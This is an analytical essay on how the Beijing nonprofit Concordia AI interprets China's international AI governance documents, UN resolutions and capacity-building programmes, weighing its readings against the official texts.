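# Concordia AI on China's international AI governance initiatives

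## Who Concordia AI is and how it reads Chinese policy

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It gives policy advice, supports people in China who work on AI safety, and promotes cooperation between China and other countries. Since 2023 it has tracked what the Chinese government, companies and scientists do about AI risks and explained it to readers abroad, and this work makes up much of its output in English. It includes explaining the documents through which China hopes to shape global AI governance.

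The run of documents began in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Some state principles, others promise to help developing countries build and use AI (which diplomats call capacity building), and the latest set up a new international organization. Several came out at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai with strong government backing. Two are dated 26 July 2025 because WAIC opened that day with a batch of launches. *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) summarizes those launches.

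| Date | Initiative |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building |
| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All |
| December 2024 | Group of Friends for AI capacity building |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
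| 26 July 2025 | Proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
| July 2026 | Founding of WAICO |

### Who runs it and who reads it

Brian Tse founded Concordia and is its chief executive. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. Kwan Yee Ng, another Concordia leader, has presented its research to foreign audiences.

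In its one clear statement about funding, in *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI described itself as independent and "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups." It did not name its funders in that statement.

Concordia analyzes Chinese policy mostly for readers outside China, and it is fairly open about its own position. Tse's op-ed for *Time* was headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast interview with Tse and Ng, Ng recalled that after ChatGPT some influential voices had described AI as a zero-sum contest and claimed that China would not act on the risks. Concordia thinks this is wrong. It has also made recommendations. When Washington and Beijing were preparing to talk about AI in late 2023, Concordia suggested in *AI Safety in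 China #5* that they discuss raising the share of research money that goes to safety.

Concordia AI's two main outlets are the newsletter "AI Safety in China" and a series of long reports called "State of AI Safety in China". It planned to publish the newsletter about every two weeks and had reached its 31st regular brief by the end of October 2026, by which time the briefs carried individual authors' names. The reports came out in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026, the last with an interactive website. Besides diplomacy, they cover technical research, domestic rules, company practice, expert opinion and, in the early editions, public opinion. Concordia says in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that it briefed more than a dozen organizations on the first report, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute.

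### How a newsletter item works

Most policy items in the newsletter start with a paragraph of background on the event, the speaker and the venue, then give the content of the speech or document, and end with a paragraph of Concordia's own judgement, headed "Implications". Concordia used this layout in the first issue and still ended items this way in 2026, for instance in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Because of this layout, a reader can usually tell what a Chinese official said from what Concordia makes of it.

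Concordia has not stated a method for these judgements, but it repeatedly considers how senior the issuer is, which risks the text names, and who will carry it out.

Concordia AI seems to give more weight to policy statements from more senior sources. *AI Safety in China #4* inferred the 2023 Initiative's importance partly from Xi's announcing it in person at a high-profile forum. The *Special Edition* (2025) on that summer's WAIC gave the 2025 Action Plan less weight because it was issued by the conference rather than directly by the central government. The same issue highlighted a warning by the scientist Zheng Nanning about loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system). Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, three months earlier. Ng's recorded talk *AI Policy in China* (2024) came closest to stating this approach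 explicitly. It sorted Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards, and ranked the resolutions of the Party's plenary meetings among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think.

Concordia also examines wording closely. When China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humanity must keep the ability to press a stop button, Concordia took this as a sign of official concern about extreme risks. It added that any government's willingness to act on such concern "remains to be seen." When the 2023 Initiative mentioned terrorists misusing AI, Concordia suggested that China might want to share information about such misuse with other countries. The second inference is a stretch, since governments mention terrorism in many documents, though Concordia hedged it with "may".

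Concordia also considers how policies will be carried out. Its main complaint about the 2025 Action Plan was that no government body had publicly taken charge of it. In 2023, it made a similar point about China's new ethics reviews for research, saying their importance would depend on how strictly officials enforced them.

The weak point in all this is inferring what officials believe from what they say. Lao Mein (2023) criticized this kind of inference before Concordia's newsletter existed, in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post by a writer in China. Foreigners were finding hope in a new Chinese guideline on AI, but Lao Mein called it a PR statement, one of the lists of pleasant phrases that Beijing puts out after international events. The post also described Concordia, under its Chinese name Anyuan, as the only significant AI safety group in the country, and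 complained that it was "only working on field-building", meaning recruiting and connecting people. One commenter replied that the post offered almost no evidence, which is fair. The complaint about field-building also looks weaker now, given what Concordia has published since, but the doubt about official language still stands.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, offers a partial answer. It acknowledges that people in China avoid contradicting the Party in public, and that some may talk about safety to look farsighted. But it points out that most of its sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and that many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, which would make no sense if the aim were to impress foreigners. This argument supports Concordia's reporting on what scientists think, but it applies much less to diplomatic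 texts, which China writes for foreigners.

### One Chinese term, several meanings

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 is also hard to translate because it covers both AI "safety" and AI "security". Concordia explained in its 2024 report that safety means preventing broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, while security means protecting the systems themselves from attack. Where the meaning is unclear, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security".

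The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", so a translator's choice between them can look like a change of policy. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major Party meeting, called for oversight systems to ensure the 安全 of AI. Concordia AI noted in its review of that year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), that the official English version used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents used "security". The choice of "safety" may be a signal to foreign readers, but it doesn't reflect a change in the Chinese wording.

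Concordia limits its subject to frontier AI risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable general models and from specialized systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The 2024 report leaves out the protection of model weights, data and buildings, but covers some borderline topics, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also leaves out lethal autonomous weapons because it focuses on non-military risks. These limits are a defensible way to keep the report to a manageable size, but they mean that Concordia's account of "AI safety in China" includes little about the Chinese army.

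The more serious objection is that the Chinese term also has a political meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a national standard for generative AI that regulators released in March 2025. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body involved in drafting the standard also helped write one set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

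The criticism names researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and a co-founder of Anthropic rather than Concordia, but it applies to Concordia too. One of its main pieces of evidence is a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which foreign analysts had read as evidence of shared concern about catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the political standard. Concordia had been similarly hopeful about the commitments, writing that they "notably align with international priorities" on frontier safety research.

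In Concordia's defence, it never hid the political side of the standard. When it described an early draft in 2023, it listed "socialist core values" among the contents and said the draft dealt with content control and similar matters, not frontier risks. A footnote in its 2024 review says that a technical document behind the standard had mentioned long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but the latest draft dropped them. This is fairly good evidence for the critics' view of what regulators prioritise, and Concordia should have put it in the main text.

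### Counting forums in Shanghai

Most of Concordia's readings are qualitative, but it has also tried to measure official interest. WAIC consists largely of "forums", sessions with their own titles and organizers. Concordia counted a forum as being about safety or governance if its title included a keyword such as "Safety", "Governance", "Law", "Trustworthy" or "Ethics".

| Year | Safety and governance forums | All forums | Share |
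|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 133 | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 15 | 107 | 14.0% |
| 2025 | 16 | over 100 | under 16% |

The share almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, partly because the conference shrank from 133 forums to 107. Had the total stayed at 133, the fifteen forums in 2024 would have made up 11.3%. Concordia gave no exact total for 2025, so it is unclear whether the share rose, which would require a total of 114 forums or fewer. Concordia called the level "roughly consistent" with the year before.

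The count is some evidence of government policy, because four central ministries co-organize WAIC, including the internet regulator and the economic planning agency. A subject they disliked would not get fifteen slots. But the count depends on titles, so a session on AI and law counts the same as one on losing control of advanced systems, and a session that discusses safety under another name isn't counted. For example, Concordia's 2024 count for the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, was zero out of seven, although speakers at two of the seven had talked about safety. The keyword rule also picks up Concordia's own forums at WAIC, which make up a small part of the count.

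The number of safety forums also doesn't measure how prominent safety was at WAIC. In 2025 the number hardly changed, but WAIC gave one of its main sessions to safety for the first time. The host was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had proposed a better test of the association's influence: how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at WAIC, and whether concrete commitments followed. It also judged that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was AI innovation for economic growth, despite any concern they had signalled. The number of safety forums could rise without that priority changing.

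### Concordia's own stake

Concordia takes part in many of the events it describes. An early example is the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where Tse gave other participants Concordia's first report. People disagreed about whether China should attend, and *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023) reported that Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had urged the government to withdraw the invitation. Afterwards Concordia firmly supported China's inclusion, writing that China's presence and its signature on the summit's declaration showed that dialogue with the West could produce results. The next year Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited to the follow-up summit in Seoul.

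Concordia AI has closer ties in China. It hosted a forum on frontier safety at WAIC in 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024) and in each of the next two years. In July 2025, it and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, released a framework for developers of general-purpose models. The framework sets "red lines" and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. That month, Tse signed the "Shanghai Consensus", in which Chinese and foreign scientists warned that future systems may escape human control. He also advises WAIC on AI governance and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Abroad, Ng is a listed contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

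All this gets Concordia into the room. Its staff heard Premier Li Qiang open WAIC in 2025, and they could tell readers that the speech went into more depth than the official summary, because the full text never came out. (They didn't relay what the extra depth was.)

It also means that Concordia often assesses organisations it has ties to, and sometimes its own work. Its chief executive advises the conference that issued the 2025 Action Plan. The industry alliance whose committee Tse sits on launched the company commitments that Concordia found encouraging. The 2025 WAIC newsletter cited a framework that Concordia had written with Shanghai AI Lab as evidence that the lab was acting on its safety ideas. Concordia disclosed its co-authorship there, but the judgement is still not independent. A group in Beijing that depends on such invitations also has an obvious reason to be polite about the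 government, whoever funds it.

If Concordia is biased, the bias is more likely to be in what it chooses to cover than in excessive praise. In the same newsletter, Concordia found little new in the Premier's message and called the companies' accounts of their safety practices "relatively generic". But for its 2024 review, it chose to cover experts who worry about frontier risks, and said so, while acknowledging that others in China see things differently. Readers can correct for this by giving more weight to Concordia's discouraging verdicts than to its hopeful ones, since the discouraging ones work against both its argument and its connections.

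## What Concordia said about China's three statements of principle

Between October 2023 and July 2025, China issued three general statements on how the world should govern AI: the 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan. None is binding, but they show which safety measures China is willing to endorse in front of other governments.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the 2023 Initiative at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), has a short preamble and eleven suggestions. Most of the suggestions concern topics outside safety as Concordia uses the term, such as sovereignty, privacy, discrimination and the rights of developing countries.

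Most of the safety content is in the fifth suggestion, where China asks for a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels", with different management for different tiers and categories of AI. China also says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, build AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Elsewhere, China calls on countries to prevent misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal groups. In the last suggestion, it supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

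Concordia AI called the Initiative the "most comprehensive document China has issued thus far" on international AI governance. That seems fair as a description of its range, but the document isn't detailed. It has no deadlines, no definition of a risk level and no account of who would do the testing.

Concordia's summary also makes the Initiative sound more focused on frontier AI risks than it is. Concordia introduced the clauses on terrorists, testing and human control as matters "relating to safety of frontier models", but the official text doesn't mention frontier models. The clause on human control comes right after data accuracy in a list of developers' duties. It could mean stopping a very capable system from escaping, or just keeping a person in charge of an automated decision.

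Officials' later speeches help Concordia's case a little, because they show that the phrase was more than filler in one document. Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited the Initiative at the UK's AI Safety Summit and brought up human control and a bigger voice for developing countries. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, as Concordia AI noted in its review of that year. But in Concordia's accounts of these speeches, neither man explains what human control would require.

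The same summary leaves out the harshest criticism in the Initiative. In the fourth suggestion, China opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This almost certainly refers to American export controls on advanced chips. A reader of Concordia's summary would learn that China wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI, but not that China thinks it is being denied that right.

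The evidence for Concordia's guess that China might want to share information about misuse by terrorists is mixed. The preamble asks countries to "enhance information exchange" on AI governance but doesn't mention terrorists. Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. The UN document, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), lists agenda items including biological weapons and the criminal use of information technology. Chinese diplomats were therefore presenting the Initiative partly as a security document.

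Some Chinese experts have since shown interest too. In February 2026 a security centre at Tsinghua University held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups was one of the main topics. The report that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), includes a chapter on whether China and the United States can curb the danger together. That is close to what Concordia had in mind, but it came from a university more than two years later and doesn't show that the Chinese government has offered to share warnings with anyone.

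Concordia AI was more careful about the proposed institution. It said it was unclear what kind of body China would support, but that China wanted the discussions to happen under the UN and would probably push for a strong role for developing countries. This was a sound reading of the text, which contained no indication that China would also set up its own organization, WAICO, headquartered in Shanghai.

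### The Shanghai Declaration

Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) at the opening of WAIC in July 2024. The Declaration opens with the "unprecedented challenges" that AI brings, "especially in terms of safety and ethics". It then calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" as countries develop the technology.

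The same four qualities appear in the 2023 Initiative, translated as "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", and again in the 2025 Action Plan. They look like a stock phrase. The change from "secure" to "safety" is probably just the translator's choice.

Concordia has said very little about the Declaration. Just after the conference, Concordia AI (2024) promised a full summary and analysis in its next newsletter. Its later review of the year has one sentence on the Declaration, which highlights preventing the misuse of AI for hacking or by terrorists. The sentence contains no judgement about how much the Declaration matters or who might act on it.

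Of these two points, only hacking was new, since the 2023 Initiative already mentioned terrorists. This fits the view of Cai (2024), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that the Declaration was meant to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. Cai thought it did so with "concrete strategies" for cooperation between governments and other groups. Concordia's sentence mentions only the two kinds of misuse, so it leaves out most of what Cai considered important.

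### The 2025 Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is longer and more practical. The tenth of its thirteen items, on safety, asks countries to assess risks promptly, build a system for testing AI, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and make AI services traceable so that they are harder to misuse.

Concordia AI went through the whole plan, not just the tenth item, and drew up a list of its safety measures:

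- risk assessments, measures against specific risks, and emergency response
- testing systems, with shared platforms for mutually recognized safety tests
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more investment in research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), transparency and safety
- ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse
- a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source communities
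- international exchange of best practices

The list is mostly accurate, but it makes some measures sound firmer than they are, most clearly the mutual recognition of safety tests. If countries accepted each other's tests, their regulators would have to agree on what counts as a good test, which would be a real step towards common rules. The official text, however, puts the idea under capacity building, in the twelfth item, between joint laboratories and training programmes. It is one of several ways leading AI countries might help developing ones, which is a much smaller proposal than a testing agreement between China and the United States.

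The "global framework" for threat information is also stronger than the official English wording, under which countries would only "promote the sharing of information". Concordia left out the ninth item, regular safety assessments of the AI that public bodies use in health care, education and transport. That measure is arguably more concrete than any on Concordia's list, and governments could start on it without negotiating with anyone.

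A bigger problem is that the 2025 Action Plan has more safety measures than the 2023 Initiative but names fewer dangers. It drops the Initiative's reference to terrorists and its demand that AI always remain under human control. It keeps "controllability" as a general aim and mentions "misuse and abuse" without indicating who might misuse AI or how. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

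| Text | Risks named | Main safety measures | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | Misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal groups; AI outside human control | Testing by risk level; explainable and traceable AI; talks on an institution within the UN | Announced by Xi; no implementing body |
| Shanghai Declaration (risks as Concordia summarized them) | Hacking; misuse by terrorists | Global cooperation on safe and controllable AI | Published by WAIC |
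| 2025 Action Plan | Misuse and abuse in general; data and privacy risks | Risk assessment and testing; threat information; emergency response; open-source guidelines | Published by WAIC; no implementing body |

Concordia AI didn't comment on this loss of detail, but it pointed out that another document from the same conference, Chinese companies' updated voluntary safety commitments, didn't define the frontier risks it was meant to address. The plan deserved the same criticism, because it is less specific than the Initiative about which dangers China has in mind. That doesn't mean Beijing had stopped caring about human control, since Premier Li said in his speech on the same day that humanity should always control AI.

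### Who stands behind the plan

Concordia AI thought the plan signalled "strong support for international safety measures" but doubted its practical effect because of who issued it and because no government body had taken charge of it.

Concordia was right that the plan formally came from WAIC. The foreign ministry published the full text on its website on the day of release but credited it to the conference. A printout of China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)* (2025) shows that the central government's main website carried the text by the next day. The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf had also posted it by 30 July, as *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025).

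So the central government was happy to spread the plan, and a conference with the Premier on stage is unlikely to have published something Beijing disliked. Still, China doesn't appear to have sent the plan to the General Assembly, as it did with the 2023 Initiative. When Chinese regulators released new safety guidance in September 2026, the official notice, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presented the series as implementing the 2023 Initiative. It didn't mention the 2025 Action Plan, although that plan was more recent and covered testing and emergency response in much more detail. The omission also suggests that the difference in rank matters, and that Concordia was right to care about who issues a document.

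The doubt about implementation is now partly out of date. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. This is the sort of emergency response the plan had called for, at least inside China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks.

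At WAIC in July 2026, ministries issued new international plans under their own names. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued one jointly with other departments, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). One of the plan's eight parts is cooperation on safety governance, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. China Daily's English article named five of the eight parts but left out safety governance, which suggests that safety was not the main selling point.

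The other plan covers AI ethics and came out under the guidance of the industry ministry. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that the plan includes risk-based regulation and ethical oversight from development through use, and that the ministry said it would work with international organizations to implement the plan.

These plans have government departments that a foreign diplomat could contact, which Concordia found missing in 2025. But the reports on them mention UN goals and agreements as their basis, not the 2025 Action Plan. The reports also don't describe any working system for recognizing other countries' safety tests or passing on warnings about threats. Concordia's doubt still holds for those two ideas, which were the Action Plan's most ambitious.

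The 2023 Initiative didn't name an implementing body either, and Concordia didn't complain about that at the time. Perhaps Concordia expected more from an action plan than from a statement of principles.

### The ministers' meetings at WAIC

China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries at WAIC in 2024. The participants discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, meaning limits that nobody should cross. Concordia AI mentioned the discussion in its review of the year but didn't report the proposed limits.

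The 2025 meeting again drew over 30 countries and international organizations. According to Concordia AI, science minister Yin Hejun called technological monopolies and unequal access to AI major challenges. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke about inclusive development and invited countries to help design the new cooperation organization. Risk prevention, safety and controllability were on the agenda, as in 2024, but the official readout did not emphasize them. Concordia concluded that the meeting was mainly about cooperation among developing countries. It added that there were no immediate results and that the meeting's significance was unclear.

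This is one of Concordia's more convincing readings. A readout is a good guide to what the host wants outsiders to remember, even though it is a poor record of what ministers said in the room. In 2025 China wanted outsiders to remember access to AI. Safety had its own main session at the conference, but the organizers seem to have thought it suited scientists and companies better than visiting ministers.

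### From the 2023 Initiative to domestic standards

The Initiative has had its clearest follow-up inside China. TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to help implement it. Concordia AI explained in *AI Safety in China #17* that the framework separates risks from the technology itself (models and algorithms, data, or AI systems) from risks in its use (affecting cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking, or ethics).

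The framework was far more specific about frontier risks than any of the three diplomatic statements. It listed the risks that AI could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, or become uncontrollable. But Concordia found that the framework's technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". The measures it offered were more general: research on explainability, tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and international work on standards.

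Companies don't have to follow the framework. The Carnegie Endowment made this point about version 2.0 (2025), but thought the document could preview future technical standards and possibly regulations. The newsletter Geopolitechs saw a similar role for it. Its article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had become cautious about new binding rules and was using TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence.

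Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, and Concordia AI led its next brief with it, under a headline about what the framework "tells us before Xi meets Trump". The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can predict or control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control. A long appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

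The appendix partly addresses Concordia's complaint about the first version by giving developers measures to take for one particular kind of advanced system. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, considered the attention to agents the main change. In an interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen explained that version 3.0 lists the risks of agents separately, along with those of robots and other AI with a body, because what agents do online can now affect the physical world.

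Wen also argued that voluntary guidance can still change what companies do, because regulators can judge companies against it during inspections. That is plausible in China, where companies have good reason to keep regulators happy. Promises that no regulator checks have a worse record. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after WAIC 2025, reported that no Chinese company that signed the international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

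## What Concordia said about capacity building through the United Nations

China issued its general principles on AI under its own name or WAIC's, but made its offers to help developing countries through the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, a little over three months after adopting a US-led resolution on AI. Concordia thought the two resolutions together gave countries a shared starting point on AI.

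### The American and Chinese resolutions

Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations, which countries can legally ignore. The Assembly can adopt a text by consensus if no country asks for a vote, though countries often do. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024) records a vote on 15 March 2024 on measures against Islamophobia, with 115 countries in favour and 44 abstaining. Six days later the Assembly adopted the American resolution on AI without a vote, and on 1 July it did the same with China's. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* described the American text as non-binding and its contents as general goals.

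China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is mainly about access to AI. In it, the Assembly encourages countries that can afford it to offer training, technical help, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so no country is obliged to provide them. The Assembly also calls for more languages in the training data of large models and asks the Secretary-General to report on the problems developing countries face. The resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" and its concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold back AI probably refer to American export controls, a point of dispute between China and the United States. The wording was mild enough for the United States to co-sponsor the resolution.

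The American resolution, whose draft is *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), also has a lot about development. But it includes a long paragraph on safety, which has no equivalent in China's resolution.

| Subject | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China's resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Encouraged, with methods that work across borders | No request; "testing" appears only in a list of stages in an AI system's life |
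| Reports of misuse and incidents | Encouraged, from users and third parties | None |
| Safeguards | More investment in security and risk management | Preamble only |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Encouraged where feasible | None |
| Open-source AI | Research on benefits and risks | Countries to consider benefits and risks |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Concordia AI summarized China's resolution as pushing for, among other things, "ensuring safeguards against malicious AI use". That gives the resolution too much credit. The word "safeguards" appears only once, in the preamble, where the Assembly recognizes that AI designed or used without adequate safeguards "could pose potential risks". The Assembly does not call for safeguards in any of the fifteen numbered paragraphs.

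The gap matters less if the two resolutions were meant to be read together. China's resolution reaffirms the American one in its preamble, and China's ambassador called the two complementary and praised the "positive role" of the United States.

### How much common ground there was

In its 2024 report, written before China's resolution existed, Concordia AI described the American resolution as the "minimum level of agreement between all countries" on AI governance. Concordia AI went further in its year-end review, writing that the two resolutions had created "a baseline global common understanding". Its main evidence was that China and the United States had co-sponsored each other's resolutions.

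The sponsor lists partly support this. About 100 countries sponsored both resolutions. Russia, Iran and Cuba sponsored only China's, and India sponsored only the American one, but none of the four forced a vote on the resolution it didn't sponsor.

These countries agree mostly on wording, which their governments understand very differently. Both resolutions define "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in nearly the same words, including full respect for human rights. China agreed to that definition twice, although a body involved in its own generative AI standard has treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

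The baseline includes especially little on frontier AI risks. Even the safety paragraph in the American resolution doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it lets each country act according to its own "priorities and circumstances". The two resolutions overlap much more on training and infrastructure than on testing.

The resolutions also didn't settle what the UN should do about AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that in February 2026, after a change of president, the United States called the UN's new scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence". This doesn't quite contradict the earlier US sponsorship of China's resolution, which supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", not in governing AI. Concordia's earlier phrase, "minimum level of agreement", was the better description.

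### The 2024 Capacity-Building Plan

China followed its resolution with the 2024 Capacity-Building Plan. According to Concordia AI, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the plan in New York at the UN's Summit of the Future on 23 September. Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024) reported that Wang spoke two days later at a separate meeting, where he warned against using AI to maintain hegemony. China and Zambia convened that meeting, according to AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024).

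The plan has five goals and ten actions. The fifth goal is safety, and Concordia picked out its clause supporting "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks, standards and governance". Frameworks are interoperable if one country can use the results of another's assessment without starting again. Concordia also noted that China wanted countries to assess risks jointly.

This clause is better evidence of common ground than China's resolution, because the American resolution also encourages "internationally interoperable" ways to find and reduce risks. But Concordia's quotation leaves out an important condition that follows. In the full text, reprinted in Backer (2025), *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, China wants the system "under the framework of the U.N.", with developing countries' interests taken into account. A government that doesn't want the UN involved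 in AI governance could accept the part Concordia quotes and reject the rest.

Concordia's short summary also left out the last of the ten actions, in which China offers to share its policies and technical practices in AI "testing, evaluation, certification, and regulation". This is the most useful safety offer in the plan because a ministry with no AI testers of its own could accept it without waiting for a global framework.

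Backer, a legal scholar, pointed out that the plan covers cooperation between richer and poorer countries, and among poorer ones, but not among rich ones. That makes sense for development aid, but it makes the plan poorly suited to frontier safety, since a few companies in the United States and China build most frontier systems.

### The Group of Friends and the workshops

In December 2024, China and Zambia started a Group of Friends for AI capacity building. Such groups are informal gatherings of UN members interested in a subject, and they can't make binding decisions. Concordia AI said that public details on the group's plans were "sparse".

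The group met for the second time on 6 May 2025 in New York, with representatives of over 70 countries and international organizations. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), China's ambassador Fu Cong said that China and Zambia had asked UN members what they wanted from the group, and would use the answers to plan regular policy exchanges and knowledge sharing. A week later, 37 representatives of 35 developing countries attended a workshop run by the foreign ministry at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

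Concordia concluded that China wanted to position itself as a leader in building developing countries' AI capacity through the UN. It contrasted this with "what China views as US-led tech protectionism", wording that leaves open whether China is right. It added that implementation details "remain sparse".

The first part of that reading was already clear from China's own statements. At the Beijing workshop, Ma called China "a keen advocate, promoter and pioneer in AI capacity building" (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu*). Concordia's complaint about details is more valuable, but it would have been stronger with the one firm number in the 2024 plan. China had promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Concordia's items on the plan and the Beijing workshop don't mention this target.

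China and the UN jointly organized the first workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening, according to SHEITC's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), a notice on a Shanghai government website. The second was in Beijing. When officials and experts from 20 countries met in Shanghai in October 2025, an Egyptian diplomat, Ahmed Saleh, counted "three workshops already" and called the pace remarkably fast. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) quoted this as praise, but by his count China still had seven of the ten workshops to hold in ten weeks. China may have counted smaller seminars towards the ten.

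According to the same article, the six-day programme included visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, along with cultural activities. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, offered three guiding principles: openness and innovation, fairness, and governance centred on the UN. None of these is about safety, but Sun also heads the ministry's arms control department, so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to be the reason.

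### Africa, BRICS and the scientific panel

China runs similar programmes outside the UN, and safety is a small part of those too. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a statement on AI cooperation with Africa, covering joint research, technology transfer, digital infrastructure and exchanges of talent. Concordia AI noted that the statement made "only a brief reference to AI safety topics", a call to prevent cyberattacks and the abuse of AI. That July, more than 40 African countries joined China in a digital cooperation plan that includes an AI cooperation centre.

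The BRICS programme has more potential. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China launched an AI centre for the group in Beijing in July 2024, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, carries out the centre's work. Concordia AI described the centre's first call for examples of cooperation as covering technology, industry projects, applications and governance. CAICT also tests AI models, and in February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. So the people running the BRICS centre have colleagues who could, if asked, teach other countries to test for frontier risks.

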